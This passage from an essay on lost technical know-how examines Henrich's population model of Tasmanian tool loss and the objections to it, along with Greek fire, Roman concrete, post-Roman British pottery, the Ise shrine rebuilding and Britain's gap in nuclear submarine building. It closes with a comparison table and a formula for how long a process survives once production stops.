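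The average skill of the new generation is therefore the old average, plus the expert's lead, minus the loss in copying:

change in average skill per generation = b ln N − (a − 0.577b) = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero. Solving for N gives the smallest number of learners that can maintain it:

N* = exp(a/b − 0.577)

The ratio a/b measures how hard the skill is to pass on. Henrich compares a skill with a ratio of 7 and one with a ratio of 9:

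| | Easier skill (a/b = 7) | Harder skill (a/b = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to maintain it | about 620 | about 4,550 |
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +1.9b | −0.1b |
| Change per generation with 800 learners | +0.3b | −1.7b |

A population of 4,000 learners keeps the easier skill and slowly loses the harder one. Henrich describes the harder skill as improving slightly at that size, but his formula gives a small loss. With 800 learners, the easier skill still improves while the harder one declines quickly. This would explain how Tasmanian stone tools could improve while bone tools disappeared.

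N is the number of learners, which is smaller than the whole population. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and gets an N of about 1,000, or 800 if older people had stopped learning new techniques. So the bottom row of the table is the closest to Tasmania.

The model could also explain why lost skills did not return. A gifted Tasmanian could have reinvented a good fishing method at any time in those four thousand years, but if her neighbours copied it badly, it would have faded again before leaving any archaeological trace. Henrich thinks this is an advantage over the simpler explanation that small groups lose skills by chance, for instance when the only two people who know one die. Chance would remove easy skills as well as hard ones, and people could bring them back.

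Because the model uses the logarithm of N, moderate changes in population make little difference. Halving the number of learners lowers the highest a/b they can sustain by only 0.7. Conversely, a small change in difficulty moves the threshold a lot, since raising a/b by one multiplies N* by 2.7. The ratios 7 and 9 are illustrations, and Henrich had no measurements of a or b for any Tasmanian tool. Without them, one can fit the model to almost any loss by choosing a suitable ratio, so it shows only that too few learners could have caused the losses.

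### Objections to the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the model's assumptions are wrong and that it doesn't fit the evidence. They point out that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill if people copied only their parents, or only what most people did.

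Henrich had partly dealt with this in 2004. If learners copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the threshold N* stays the same. That version wrongly assumes that nothing is lost when learners copy their parents. Some copying of skilled people is clearly realistic, though. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, their reply to the critique, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues note that children in many societies learn first from their parents and later from anyone noticeably better. Among the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, boys learn to hunt elephants from great hunters.

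The shape of the distribution matters less. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve. Henrich's result largely survived, although it took a bigger fall in population to produce the same loss.

The model also depends on people switching to something simpler when their skill slips. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group whose nets used to catch 100 fish a day and now catch 90. The group could switch to a hand line, but it could also practise more, trade, store food or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools do not get worse gradually. Someone who has forgotten how to make a good bowstring has a bow that doesn't work at all, not one that is 10% worse. Presumably both gradual decline and outright failure happen, depending on the tool.

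The critics' most damaging point is that Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder. If the model is right, the harder skills should have gone first. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich calls them crude rafts that women towed while swimming.

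Henrich and colleagues deferred their discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper, saying only that bone tools belong to a larger package, which presumably includes whatever people made with them. If people used the bone points to sew fitted clothes, the difficult skill that disappeared was tailoring. But the evidence for those clothes is indirect, so Tasmania is much weaker evidence for the model than its fame suggests.

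### Headcount and contact

If the model is right in general, larger populations should have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this while also considering another possible cause, such as a risky environment. Two supported the prediction and six did not. Mark Collard, a co-author of the critique, also co-wrote one of the supporting studies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013). It compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits.

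Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data, and that one did not test the prediction. They also think the population figures were poor. Fifteen Californian groups had a reliable independent estimate, and the figures agreed with it for only one of them. Another group had 360 people in one source and 3,900 in the other.

More importantly, they argue that these studies miscounted N, the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than a village or tribe. The studies treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although the Shoshone married, raided and held ceremonies together. Other groups in the sample traded widely and used the same shell money. Counting the tools in each American city would have the same problem, because a small city can get tools from everywhere else.

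Isolated groups are therefore better evidence. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools, although they lived in the tropics. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and were in touch with larger groups to the north, whose baskets and clothing resembled theirs.

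Emphasising contact makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a small group has complex tools, a defender of the theory can always suggest that the group had more contact with its neighbours than anyone recorded. Nobody has a good way to measure N for societies that left no written records.

### Experiments with larger and smaller groups

Experimenters can fix the size of a group and control who sees whose work. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups did better at tasks such as tying knots, solving jigsaw puzzles and building virtual totem poles. The participants could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy.

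An experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues in 2013 comes closest to the Tasmanian story. They showed each group how to make two tools, a simple one that earned little and a complex one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to fall back on the simple tool and lose the ability to make the complex one.

Other results are less favourable to the population model. Caldwell and Millen found no link between group size and skill in 2010, which Henrich and colleagues put down to the difficulty of the task. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes over several generations. The planes flew further over time when each participant could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. People in the larger groups had better planes available to copy, but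 may have had too much to remember. The participants who learned from one maker improved about as much as people who worked alone, so most of their improvement may have come from trial and error.

The experiments therefore support the model when learners can tell whose work is best and understand how it was done. The model is also about skills that people cannot easily work out for themselves, but a paper plane is so easy to make that nobody needs an expert.

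In 2015 A. V. Bell tested the model outside the laboratory by studying women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their skills followed the Gumbel distribution, and his estimates of a and b suggested that the technique could easily decline if the teachers were not good enough. Captain Cook's expedition had admired the weaving, but Tongans lost the technique after European contact and later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

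### Kayaks in northwest Greenland

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, are a much smaller population than the Tasmanians were. They number about 750 today (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018, *Introducing the North Water*). Their ancestors brought kayaks to northwest Greenland several centuries before Europeans came. But when the explorer John Ross met the Inughuit in 1818, they had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, and they believed they were alone in the universe.

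They got these tools back in the 1860s, when about sixteen Inuit from Baffin Island joined and taught them. According to *Living in an oasis*, the migrants' leader, Qillarsuaq, had killed two people and was on the run when he headed north. He decided to leave Greenland after about six years, so the teaching did not take long.

*Life around the North Water ecosystem* describes the loss as a long process. The climate turned colder and whaling with large boats stopped. Then, after a period of isolation in which the population shrank, people no longer built kayaks or other equipment that needed wood. People often blame the loss on an epidemic, but Hastrup and colleagues connect epidemics with a later fall in the population, not with the loss of the tools. The date of the loss is also uncertain. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2017) reports that a kayak found in the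 region in 1921 had a surprisingly recent radiocarbon date.

The mention of wood suggests another explanation, because people without materials will stop building kayaks even if many of them know how. European ships came to the area throughout the nineteenth century and could supply wood, so by the 1860s the Inughuit had a new source of material as well as new teachers. The case fits the population model, but a shortage of wood could also explain the loss. It is better evidence about recovery. Other Inuit still had the know-how, so sixteen visitors were enough to restore what the Inughuit had gone without for at least two generations.

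### A few hundred specialists with records

Many modern specialisms have fewer practitioners than Tasmania had learners. American nuclear weapons design, for example, had an estimated fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s. In Henrich's formula, 800 learners can sustain a skill with a ratio a/b of up to 7.3, 300 learners up to 6.3, and 70 learners up to 4.8. Taken literally, the formula implies that weapons designers should be much worse than Tasmanian toolmakers at keeping a difficult skill alive.

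Modern specialists have several advantages that the population model leaves out. They do the work full time. Vaesen and colleagues point out that when people specialise, a society can master harder skills even though fewer people practise each one. Employers can also choose recruits from thousands of people who have already studied the relevant science. Headcount alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a modern specialism will survive.

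The formula can also show how records help. Suppose that learners could study a perfect record of the best practitioner who ever lived as easily as they could watch a living one. For the harder skill with 800 learners, the best practitioner in each generation without the record is about 1.7b worse than the last, which adds up to 17b after ten generations. With the record, every generation starts from the same standard and its best practitioner is always about 1.7b below it, so the losses from copying don't accumulate.

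This works only for knowledge that can be recorded. For tacit knowledge the original formula still applies, with N as the number of people learning directly from one another. The formula also assumes that each generation learns and practises. If a ban on designing bombs or training frontier AI models stopped that, the original number of practitioners would soon matter less than how long they lived and what they had written down.

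Small specialisms can also be lost because they depend on a few patrons, even when there are no copying errors. Henrich and colleagues describe potters in the Levant, in the fifth and third millennia BC, who shaped their pots on a wheel. This was more efficient than the usual hand methods, but only a few specialists could do it, and they worked only for the elite. Each time political and economic upheaval struck the elite, the potters' workshops closed and the technique was lost. The technique did not last until many more potters knew it. A few hundred specialists who all depend on one government or a handful of companies are vulnerable in the same way, and their records will help only if somebody later pays people to learn from them.

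## Secrecy and the collapse of supporting institutions: Greek fire and Roman concrete

Like the Levantine potters, the makers of Greek fire depended on a single patron, the Byzantine emperor, who had a military reason to keep their number small. Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy vessels. It stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning even on water. The Byzantines first used it in the 670s, against Arab fleets attacking Constantinople, and in 941 a small flotilla armed with it drove off a much larger Russian fleet.

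### Who held the secret of Greek fire

Theophanes, a chronicler of the early ninth century, credits the invention of Greek fire to Kallinikos, a builder who had fled to Constantinople from Syria. A later chronicler, George Kedrenos, says that a family descended from Kallinikos still made it in Kedrenos's own time. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII wrote a manual of government telling his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for the fire. The son was to say that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great on condition that only Christians made it, and only in the capital. Constantine VII also wrote that a general had once taken a bribe to hand some over, and that fire from heaven killed him as he entered a church.

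The story about the angel is hard to reconcile with the one about Kallinikos, who lived more than three centuries after Constantine the Great. But Kedrenos and Constantine VII agree that very few people made the fire.

None of these writers explains how the makers divided the work, so modern historians have had to infer it. *Secrecy, technology, and war* (Roland, 2017) treats Greek fire as a system made up of the fuel, the equipment that held and sprayed it, a ship that could carry this equipment, and a trained crew. Someone who made the fuel did not need to know how to build the equipment, and the crew could use both without being able to make either. The historian John Haldon also studies the equipment and the liquid together. His *‘Greek fire’ revisited* (2006) reports that scholars now widely agree that the liquid was based on petroleum and was not the explosive that some had earlier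 proposed.

One test of this view came in the early ninth century, when the Bulgars took the Byzantine port of Mesembria and, by Theophanes's account, found 36 of the bronze spraying tubes and a supply of the liquid. Cartwright notes in *Greek Fire* that they could not use what they had captured. They had the fuel and part of the equipment, but no trained crew. However, the Bulgars fought mainly on land and may not have tried very hard. Arab armies had their own petroleum weapons, so the Byzantines' secret was probably how to spray burning oil from a ship, not the idea of burning oil.

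### The price of dividing a secret

Dividing a secret protects it from enemies because a deserter or prisoner can betray only the part he knows. But the weapon works only if every part survives, so losing any one of them means losing the weapon. Some invented numbers show how large this cost can be. Suppose that the secret has four parts. An enemy has a one-in-five chance of ever getting hold of what a given person knows, and each person has a 95% chance of passing his knowledge on to a successor in the next generation. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

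| Arrangement | Chance that the enemy gets the whole secret | Chance that it survives ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| One person knows everything | 20% | 60% |
| Four people know one part each | 0.2% | 13% |
| Eight people, two for each part | 1.7% | 90% |

In the last row, if one of the two people who know a part dies without a successor, the other trains a replacement. This makes the secret much more likely to survive, but also about ten times as likely to leak as when only four people share it. Companies that build frontier AI face a similar tradeoff when they keep their methods from competitors.

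Real risks are not independent. If everyone who knows part of the secret lives in one city and works for one emperor, a single disaster can remove all of them, including anyone meant as a backup. Constantine VII's rule that only the capital could make Greek fire kept it from foreigners, but it also meant the secret might not survive the capital's fall.

### Why Greek fire fell out of use

Open Forum's *The mystery of Greek fire* says the recipe was lost when the empire fell to the Ottomans in 1453, although the late uses it documents date from 1099 and 1108. Brewminate, a history website, says there is no record of the weapon's use from the Fourth Crusade (1202–1204) onwards, for unknown reasons. The earlier date seems more likely. Medieval writers used the name "Greek fire" for many incendiary weapons, so its appearance in an account of a later siege is weak evidence that the Byzantine weapon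 was still in use. If the weapon was already out of use before the crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204, the Byzantines lost it while they still had an emperor, a capital and enemies at sea.

One possible cause is a loss of oil supplies. Constantine VII's manual lists natural oil wells near the north-eastern shore of the Black Sea, a region where Byzantine influence came and went. Another is the decline of the navy, which the emperors of the late twelfth century neglected. The Byzantine historian Niketas Choniates says that Constantinople had only about twenty decaying ships when the crusaders arrived. Without a working fleet, crews would have had no way to practise and emperors would have had little reason to pay for the fuel. The system could have stopped working even if somebody still knew the recipe. No surviving document records which part failed first.

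Haldon oversaw a televised attempt to rebuild the weapon, and Archaeology Magazine reviewed it. The team had one twelfth-century illustration to work from and used an improvised modern fuel. Haldon's wish for historical accuracy often clashed with the technicians' concern for safety. As with the modern Babylonian stews, nobody can check the result against an original.

### What was lost of Roman concrete

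Making Roman concrete took far more people than making Greek fire, and nobody kept the method secret. Builders bound lumps of rock or brick with a mortar of lime and volcanic ash. Plain lime mortar hardens slowly by absorbing carbon dioxide from the air. The silica and alumina in the ash react with lime and water to form a strong binder, so mortar with ash can also set under water. Ancient Ports Antiques dates the use of ash from Pozzuoli, on the Gulf of Naples, to around 200 BC. The architect Vitruvius described the materials and methods in about 30 BC, and medieval monks copied his book.

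Masons around the Mediterranean never stopped building churches and city walls with lime mortar, but building on the Roman scale disappeared, especially in the sea. The American Ceramic Society Bulletin describes a project that drilled into the concrete of eleven Roman harbours and found ash from the Gulf of Naples in all of them. Ships carried about 20,000 tonnes of it to Caesarea, in what is now Israel. Roman builders knew that their harbours needed this ash, unlike the smiths of Damascus, who did not know that their steel needed vanadium. Even with a copy of Vitruvius, later engineers on that coast could not have followed his instructions without a merchant fleet to bring the ash.

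The city of Rome had volcanic ash nearby, but it lost the institutions that paid for building. In the second half of the seventh century, the city's Byzantine administration was declining and the Church could not yet replace it, so the building industry languished. The popes of the early eighth century had to create a new way of organising large projects. Archaeologists still debate whether harbour engineers forgot how to use concrete in the sea or stopped using it.

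The know-how for making Roman concrete is not strictly lost today. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Proposal to return to Roman concrete* (2025), Manuel Herrador, a professor of concrete structures, says that the formulation is well known because it survives in writing, and that manufacturers can make similar concretes under current regulations. The American Ceramic Society Bulletin says that nobody has replicated Roman concrete's unique characteristics, but it also reports a reproduction of the mortar from Trajan's Markets, a complex built in Rome around AD 100. Between 28 and 180 days after mixing, the work needed to extend a crack in the new mortar rose about thirteenfold, and the same crystals that reinforce the original grew in it. Other features of the old concrete took centuries to develop, so no modern laboratory could have reproduced them yet.

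### Quicklime at Privernum and Pompeii

Vitruvius's readers may have misunderstood one step of the process. Burning limestone produces quicklime, which gives off a lot of heat when it meets water. Readers have usually taken Vitruvius to mean that builders slaked the quicklime, by adding water to it, before mixing it with ash. Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, argue that Roman builders added quicklime directly to the mix, either instead of slaked lime or along with it.

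Seymour and colleagues studied ten fragments of mortar from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. Like most Roman mortar, it contains white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had attributed to poor mixing or badly burned limestone. Seymour's team mapped the chemical elements in the lumps under an electron microscope and identified the minerals from the way they scattered laser light. The lumps were porous and contained forms of calcium carbonate that tend to develop when little water is present. Quicklime could explain both features, because it swells and cracks as it reacts with water, and the heat of the reaction dries out its surroundings.

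Seymour and colleagues then tested whether such lumps could help concrete repair itself. They added quicklime to a modern mix of Portland cement, coal ash, sand and water, let it harden for 28 days, split the samples and fixed the halves about half a millimetre apart. Concrete can usually seal cracks only up to about 0.2 millimetres wide without help. When they ran water through the gap, the flow began at 10 to 30 litres an hour and fell almost to zero within one to three weeks, as calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, filled the crack. Water still flowed through a control sample without quicklime after 30 days. The Romans did not have Portland cement, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about their walls.

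More direct evidence comes from Pompeii, where the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a house that workers were still repairing, along with their tools and heaps of materials. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) compares a heap of dry, ready-mixed mortar with an unfinished wall, two completed walls and some repairs. The heap contained volcanic ash and granules of lime.

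The lime has since turned into carbonate, so Vaserman and colleagues had to infer whether it had been quicklime or slaked lime in AD 79. First, they ground the lime from each sample for increasing lengths of time and measured how its absorption of infrared light changed, which depends on how orderly its crystals are. Second, they measured the proportions of heavy and light carbon and oxygen atoms, which depend partly on how much water was present when the carbonate formed. They compared the results with those from quicklime and slaked lime they had made. In both tests, the heap and the unfinished wall resembled the quicklime. In the second test, the repair mortar was closer to slaked lime. Broken jars in the house also contained lime, which the researchers think the builders had slaked for repairs and for the plaster under wall paintings.

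The builders therefore seem to have used quicklime for walls and slaked lime for finishing. This contradicts the usual reading of Vitruvius, in which structural concrete needs slaked lime. Seymour and colleagues suggest that people have misread him. He calls lime for plaster *macerata*, or soaked, but structural lime *extincta*, which could mean that builders wetted it together with the other ingredients. Vaserman and colleagues add that he may have described only late Republican practice, about a century before the eruption.

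The two studies share a senior author, Admir Masic of MIT, so they are not independent. In *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, a different group (Zhu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) examined concrete from a latrine at Hadrian's Villa, near Rome, and found similar features but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. They prefer a simpler explanation, that the builders burned some of the limestone incompletely and slaked some of the lime only partly, and that the rest of the change happened slowly in the wall. Because all the lime had turned to calcite, they could not tell whether a given particle had been quicklime or slaked lime. Vaserman and colleagues believe their own tests can distinguish the two. Both groups could be right about their own samples, and as Live Science observes, it is hard to tell how widespread hot mixing was.

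If Masic's group is right, scholars misunderstood how some Roman builders made concrete even though they had Vitruvius's text. Hot mixing would still not be a lost technique, because builders have also used it for more recent lime mortars. The masons at Pompeii must have known from the heat that they were using quicklime, but they could hardly have known that it would still be sealing cracks centuries later.

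### Whether Roman concrete is better than modern concrete

In *Material durability, material failure, and material investment*, Provis (2024) warns of survivorship bias in comparing Roman concrete with modern concrete, because the Roman buildings still standing are the ones that did not fall down. He also points out an essential difference, that Roman concrete had no steel in it. Both points matter here because people who describe Roman concrete as a lost secret usually assume that it was better than modern concrete.

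Most modern concrete contains steel bars because concrete alone is weak when bent or stretched. The steel eventually rusts, and the rust expands and cracks the concrete. Hillhouse (2019), in *Was Roman Concrete Better?*, explains that Roman builders did without steel by using arches, domes and sheer weight to keep the concrete in compression. This works for the Pantheon but not for a skyscraper or a highway overpass. Roman chemistry would not necessarily help modern structures either. According to Scientific American's *Meet the 1,900-year-old latrine helping explain how Roman concrete grew stronger*, the reaction with carbon dioxide that strengthened the latrine would gradually remove the alkalinity that protects steel from rust.

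Modern builders have good reasons not to use Roman concrete. Herrador accepts that it is more durable than the concretes in common use, but it is also weaker and slower to set. Even its advantage in durability is difficult to measure because modern concrete has existed for only about 200 years, as ChemistryViews notes.

### Pots and mortar in post-Roman Britain

In Britain, people lost crafts that were neither secret nor especially difficult. During the fourth century, potteries in Oxfordshire and the New Forest made huge numbers of pots on the wheel and sold them through towns and markets. The Roman army and administration kept money moving through this economy by collecting taxes and spending them. New coins stopped arriving in quantity soon after 400, and many of the remaining troops left for the Continent in 407. Within a few generations the big potteries had closed. People either shaped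 their pots by hand and fired them in bonfires, or did without pottery. They also stopped building in mortared stone and used timber instead. Bryan Ward-Perkins writes in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that the potter's wheel did not return to Britain for almost three hundred years.

The evidence for this is mostly broken pottery. Archaeologists find large quantities of fourth-century fragments, even on modest farms, but very few from the late fifth century. Graves from that time contain handmade pots, and sometimes Roman ones that were already old when buried.

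Archaeologists disagree about how quickly the change happened. They date Roman pots largely by the coins found with them, so once new coins stop, they may be unable to tell a pot made in 430 from one made in 395. The industries may therefore have lasted decades longer than the traditional dates suggest. At Chedworth, a villa in Gloucestershire, radiocarbon dates announced in 2020 indicate that somebody laid a mosaic after 424, so at least one owner could still hire skilled craftsmen. At Wroxeter, in Shropshire, Philip Barker believed that people were still building large timber structures in the centre of the Roman town in the sixth century, but Alan Lane has since argued that the evidence is too weak. Other scholars object to calling the change a decline, since wooden bowls and halls served people well and rarely leave traces. If these arguments are right, the Roman crafts ended later and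 more gradually, but none of them shows that British potters were still using the wheel in 550.

A wheel and a large kiln are worth having only if the potter can sell a great many pots, which requires markets, passable roads and customers with money. Mortar needs lime-burners, plenty of fuel and clients who want stone buildings. When the army, the towns and the coinage disappeared, craftsmen lost their buyers and suppliers at the same time. Demand for the Saturn V also vanished, but its contractors' welders could look for work elsewhere in an industry that survived. A British potter had no similar alternative, and a child had little reason to learn a trade that no longer provided a living. Britons still lived among Roman walls, but having these examples did not preserve the skill of building them.

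Mortared building returned because people who could do it arrived from abroad. Missionaries from Rome were building churches in Kent from about 600. Bede, a monk who wrote in the early eighth century, says that in the 670s the abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons from Gaul to build a stone church at Monkwearmouth, in northern England. Biscop also sent for glassmakers, because nobody in Britain knew their craft, and Bede says they taught it to the English. The skill does not seem to have lasted at the monastery. In 764 a later abbot, Cuthbert, wrote to the bishop of Mainz asking for someone who could make glass vessels, because his own people did not know how.

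## What the historical losses had in common

Abbot Cuthbert could write to Mainz for a glassmaker because people there still knew the craft. Most of the losses described so far had no such simple remedy, and several possible causes were usually present together. A list of losses can't show what causes loss, because a feature that all the lost crafts share may be as common among crafts that survived. Two comparison cases help. At the Ise shrine in Japan, a small body of carpenters has kept an ancient way of building in use for most of thirteen centuries. In Britain, the makers of nuclear submarines lost part of their skill in about a decade.

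### Rebuilding Ise every twenty years

Ise is the most revered shrine of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion. Its buildings are plain cypress with thatched roofs, and their pillars stand directly in the ground, so they decay quickly. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, builders first replaced the inner shrine in 690 and have normally repeated the work about every twenty years. The 63rd rebuilding began in 2025. The Independent's *Why Japan’s most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* (2025) reports that it will cost $390 million and take about nine years, ending in 2033.

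This schedule preserves every kind of carrier except written records. Ten carpenters' studios are based at Ise permanently, and others come in for the rebuilding. Foresters plant cypress groves for future shrines, and growers spend about eight years raising reeds long enough for the roofs. The new shrine goes up beside the old one, which stands until the work is finished, so the carpenters always have a specimen to consult. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, describes craftsmen who take part twice, first as novices and then as experts who train the next group. Each round takes eight or nine years, which leaves a gap of only eleven or twelve years before the next.

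The founders may not have chosen the interval with training in mind. Visit Mie's *Understanding true “sustainability” as demonstrated by Ise Jingu’s 2000-year-old traditions* gives one theory that it matches the time needed to pass on carpentry skills. Another theory is that it matches how long people could store the rice that paid for the work.

Civil war interrupted the rebuilding schedule at Ise, and nobody rebuilt the inner shrine between 1462 and 1585, which meant about five missed rounds. No one who had worked on the last shrine could still have been alive. Inoue writes in *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi* that the buildings fell into ruin and that the priests and carpenters who rebuilt them "had no exact memory of the shrines". They could still build a wooden shrine, but it differed from the original. The craft survived gaps of a decade or so but lost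 its exact form in this gap of more than a century.

### Britain's gap in submarine building

In the three decades after its first nuclear submarine, Britain built 26 of them, all but three at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. Each class followed the last closely enough for designers to move from one to the next. Then the Cold War ended and orders fell. The Barrow shipyard laid the keel of the last Vanguard-class submarine in February 1993 and that of the first Astute-class submarine in January 2001.

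RAND describes the consequences in *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the Ministry of Defence. Employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Building surface ships in the meantime kept some people employed but did not exercise the same skills. Suppliers left the business, so parts the designers had planned to reuse were no longer available. Barrow's craftsmen had been used to drawings with little detail and had relied on years of experience to decide how to build from them. By the time work on the Astute began, much of that experience had gone.

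The ministry signed a contract for three submarines in March 1997. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers helped, about a dozen at Barrow and the rest over a secure data link from the United States. They set up the design software, began producing detailed drawings and taught the yard's staff to fit out large sections of a submarine before joining them. One of them eventually became director of the project. The Royal Navy commissioned the first boat, HMS Astute, in August 2010. According to the National Audit Office's figures for 2009, the boat was 57 months late and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above its original price.

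Electric Boat had these people to lend partly because the United States had avoided a gap of its own. In the early 1990s the US government considered closing the company's yard for some years and then reopening it. RAND had estimated that this would cost about £1 billion, mostly for rebuilding and retraining the workforce, according to its earlier British study, *Sustaining Design and Production Resources*. The government instead bought an extra Seawolf-class submarine to keep the yard working.

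The 53% had other causes besides the know-how Barrow had lost. The ministry had handed responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, and had cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four. It had also expected the new software to save labour, but the software added to costs. RAND blamed the gap for some of the trouble but warned that its effect would be difficult to separate from that of the other causes. But some of these mistakes also came from lost know-how, since the ministry no longer had enough experienced people to see that the plan was unrealistic.

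American help got the first boat built but did not solve the industry's problems. Scott (2026) reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that only five of the seven Astutes had left the yard by February 2026, and that the programme's cost had passed £12 billion. The government now intends to build at regular intervals, roughly as is done at Ise. In 2025 it announced a plan to expand the industry until it can build a new submarine every 18 months (Breaking Defense, 2025).

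### The cases side by side

In the table, "none known" under unrecognised inputs means only that nobody has found one.

| Case | Practitioners | Unwritten steps | Unrecognised input | Demand | Records | Specimens | Supporting industry | Outcome, with time and cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Almost none left by 2000 | Yes | An impurity | Ended, then returned | Few | In old warheads | Only a pilot line left | Lost; recovered by 2008, with a $69 million overrun |
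| Wootz Damascus blades | Unknown | Yes | Probably trace metals | Perhaps falling | Inadequate | Many | Ore may have changed | Lost about 1750; close copies by 1998, cost unknown |
| Greek fire | Very few | Probably | Unknown | Navy in decline | None survive | None | Oil supply uncertain | Probably lost by 1204; never recovered |
| Tasmanian bone tools | At most about 1,000 learners | All | None known | Uncertain | None | Buried | No outside contact | Gone about 3,500 years ago; still absent when Europeans came |
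| Inughuit kayaks | Few | All | None known | Probably continued | None | Uncertain | Wood scarce | Lost locally; relearned from migrants within about six years |
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Many | Yes | None known | Collapsed | None known | Many | Collapsed | Absent for almost 300 years |
| Roman harbour concrete | Many | Some | None known | Collapsed | Vitruvius's book | Many | Ash trade ended | Long out of use; not strictly lost today |
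| F-1 rocket engine | 324 found in 1992 | Yes | None known | Ended | Extensive | Several engines | Active | Dormant in 1992, with a restart estimate of $315 million; since replaced |
| American nuclear testing | Teams dispersed | Yes | None known | Suspended in 1992 | Extensive | Warheads in stock | Mostly in disuse | Withering; two to three years for a fully instrumented test |
| British nuclear submarines | Yard staff down by three-quarters | Yes | None known | Fell, then returned | Drawings with little detail | Boats in service | Suppliers left | Partly lost; first boat 57 months late, contract 53% over price |
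| Ise shrine | Ten studios, plus others | Yes | None known | Regular, except 1462–1585 | Some | Old shrine beside the new | Dedicated groves | Craft survived; exact form did not |
| TEA laser | A few laboratories | Yes | Details people overlooked | Strong | Incomplete papers | Working lasers | Active | Never lost; newcomers learned by contact |
| Sapphire measurement | One Moscow group | Yes | Details people overlooked | Continuous | Partial | Crystals | Active | Never lost; others matched it after about 20 years |

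No single condition in the table is present in every loss and absent from every survival. Unwritten steps appear in every row, so they cannot explain why some crafts disappeared and others did not. Having few practitioners does not explain it either. Roman Britain lost its pottery industry despite having many potters, while a single group in Moscow kept the sapphire measurement going for years. Specimens survived most of the losses, so they did not prevent them, though they helped later investigators. Roman builders stopped working in the sea despite good records, and British potters had probably managed without manuals for centuries before their industry collapsed.

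Unrecognised inputs mattered for Fogbank and probably for wootz. But this column is the least reliable, because people usually discover such an input only after the process fails. The F-1 may well have had several that nobody will find unless somebody tries to build the engine again.

The end of demand is a better explanation, since it came before most of the modern losses and at least two of the older ones. But it doesn't always lead to a loss. Rocketdyne could reopen its Delta engine line after 21 years without an order because its staff had been building other engines in the meantime. British potters lost their customers and the surrounding economy at the same time, and the potter's wheel disappeared. The damage done by a gap in demand therefore seems to depend on the state of the surrounding industry.

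### Why carriers fail together

Taken together, these conditions form a pattern that the table supports. Know-how is lost when all its carriers fail before anyone wants the product again, and they fail together because practice has ended. During production, ordinary work maintains each carrier. Newcomers learn from experienced staff, suppliers have a reason to stay, workers replace worn tools, and mistakes in the instructions show up in the product. Once production stops, this maintenance continues only if someone pays for it separately.

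"All its carriers" needs a more exact meaning, because Fogbank was lost even though some records, a pilot line and warheads full of the old material survived. A process consists of steps, and each step has its own carriers. A step survives as long as its longest-lasting carrier, but the process survives only as long as its shortest-lived step:

L = min over steps i of [ max over carriers j of T(i, j) ]

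Here T(i, j) is how long carrier j preserves step i after production stops, and L is how long the whole process survives. Know-how is lost if L is shorter than the time until somebody wants the product again.

Suppose a process has three steps. The first is recorded in drawings that will last a century. Only the staff know the second, and the last of them will die in 40 years. The third happens by itself in an old machine, which the company scraps after five years. L is then five years, and a better archive of the first step would not lengthen it. This is roughly what happened with Fogbank. Its makers could have written down most of the steps, but the useful impurity depended entirely on the old method of purification.

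Several earlier findings fit this account. Secrecy reduces the number of carriers for each step, and a large workforce increases it. Electric Boat's designers were an extra carrier for many of the steps that Barrow had lost. Working out a missing step may take an afternoon or two centuries, and the formula doesn't predict how hard it will be.

The pattern is that practice ended first, while people could still do the work, which is more than the trivial point that nobody practises a lost craft. This clearly happened with Fogbank and at Barrow, and almost certainly at Ise. Practice also ended first with the F-1, though in 1992 the know-how had not yet been lost.

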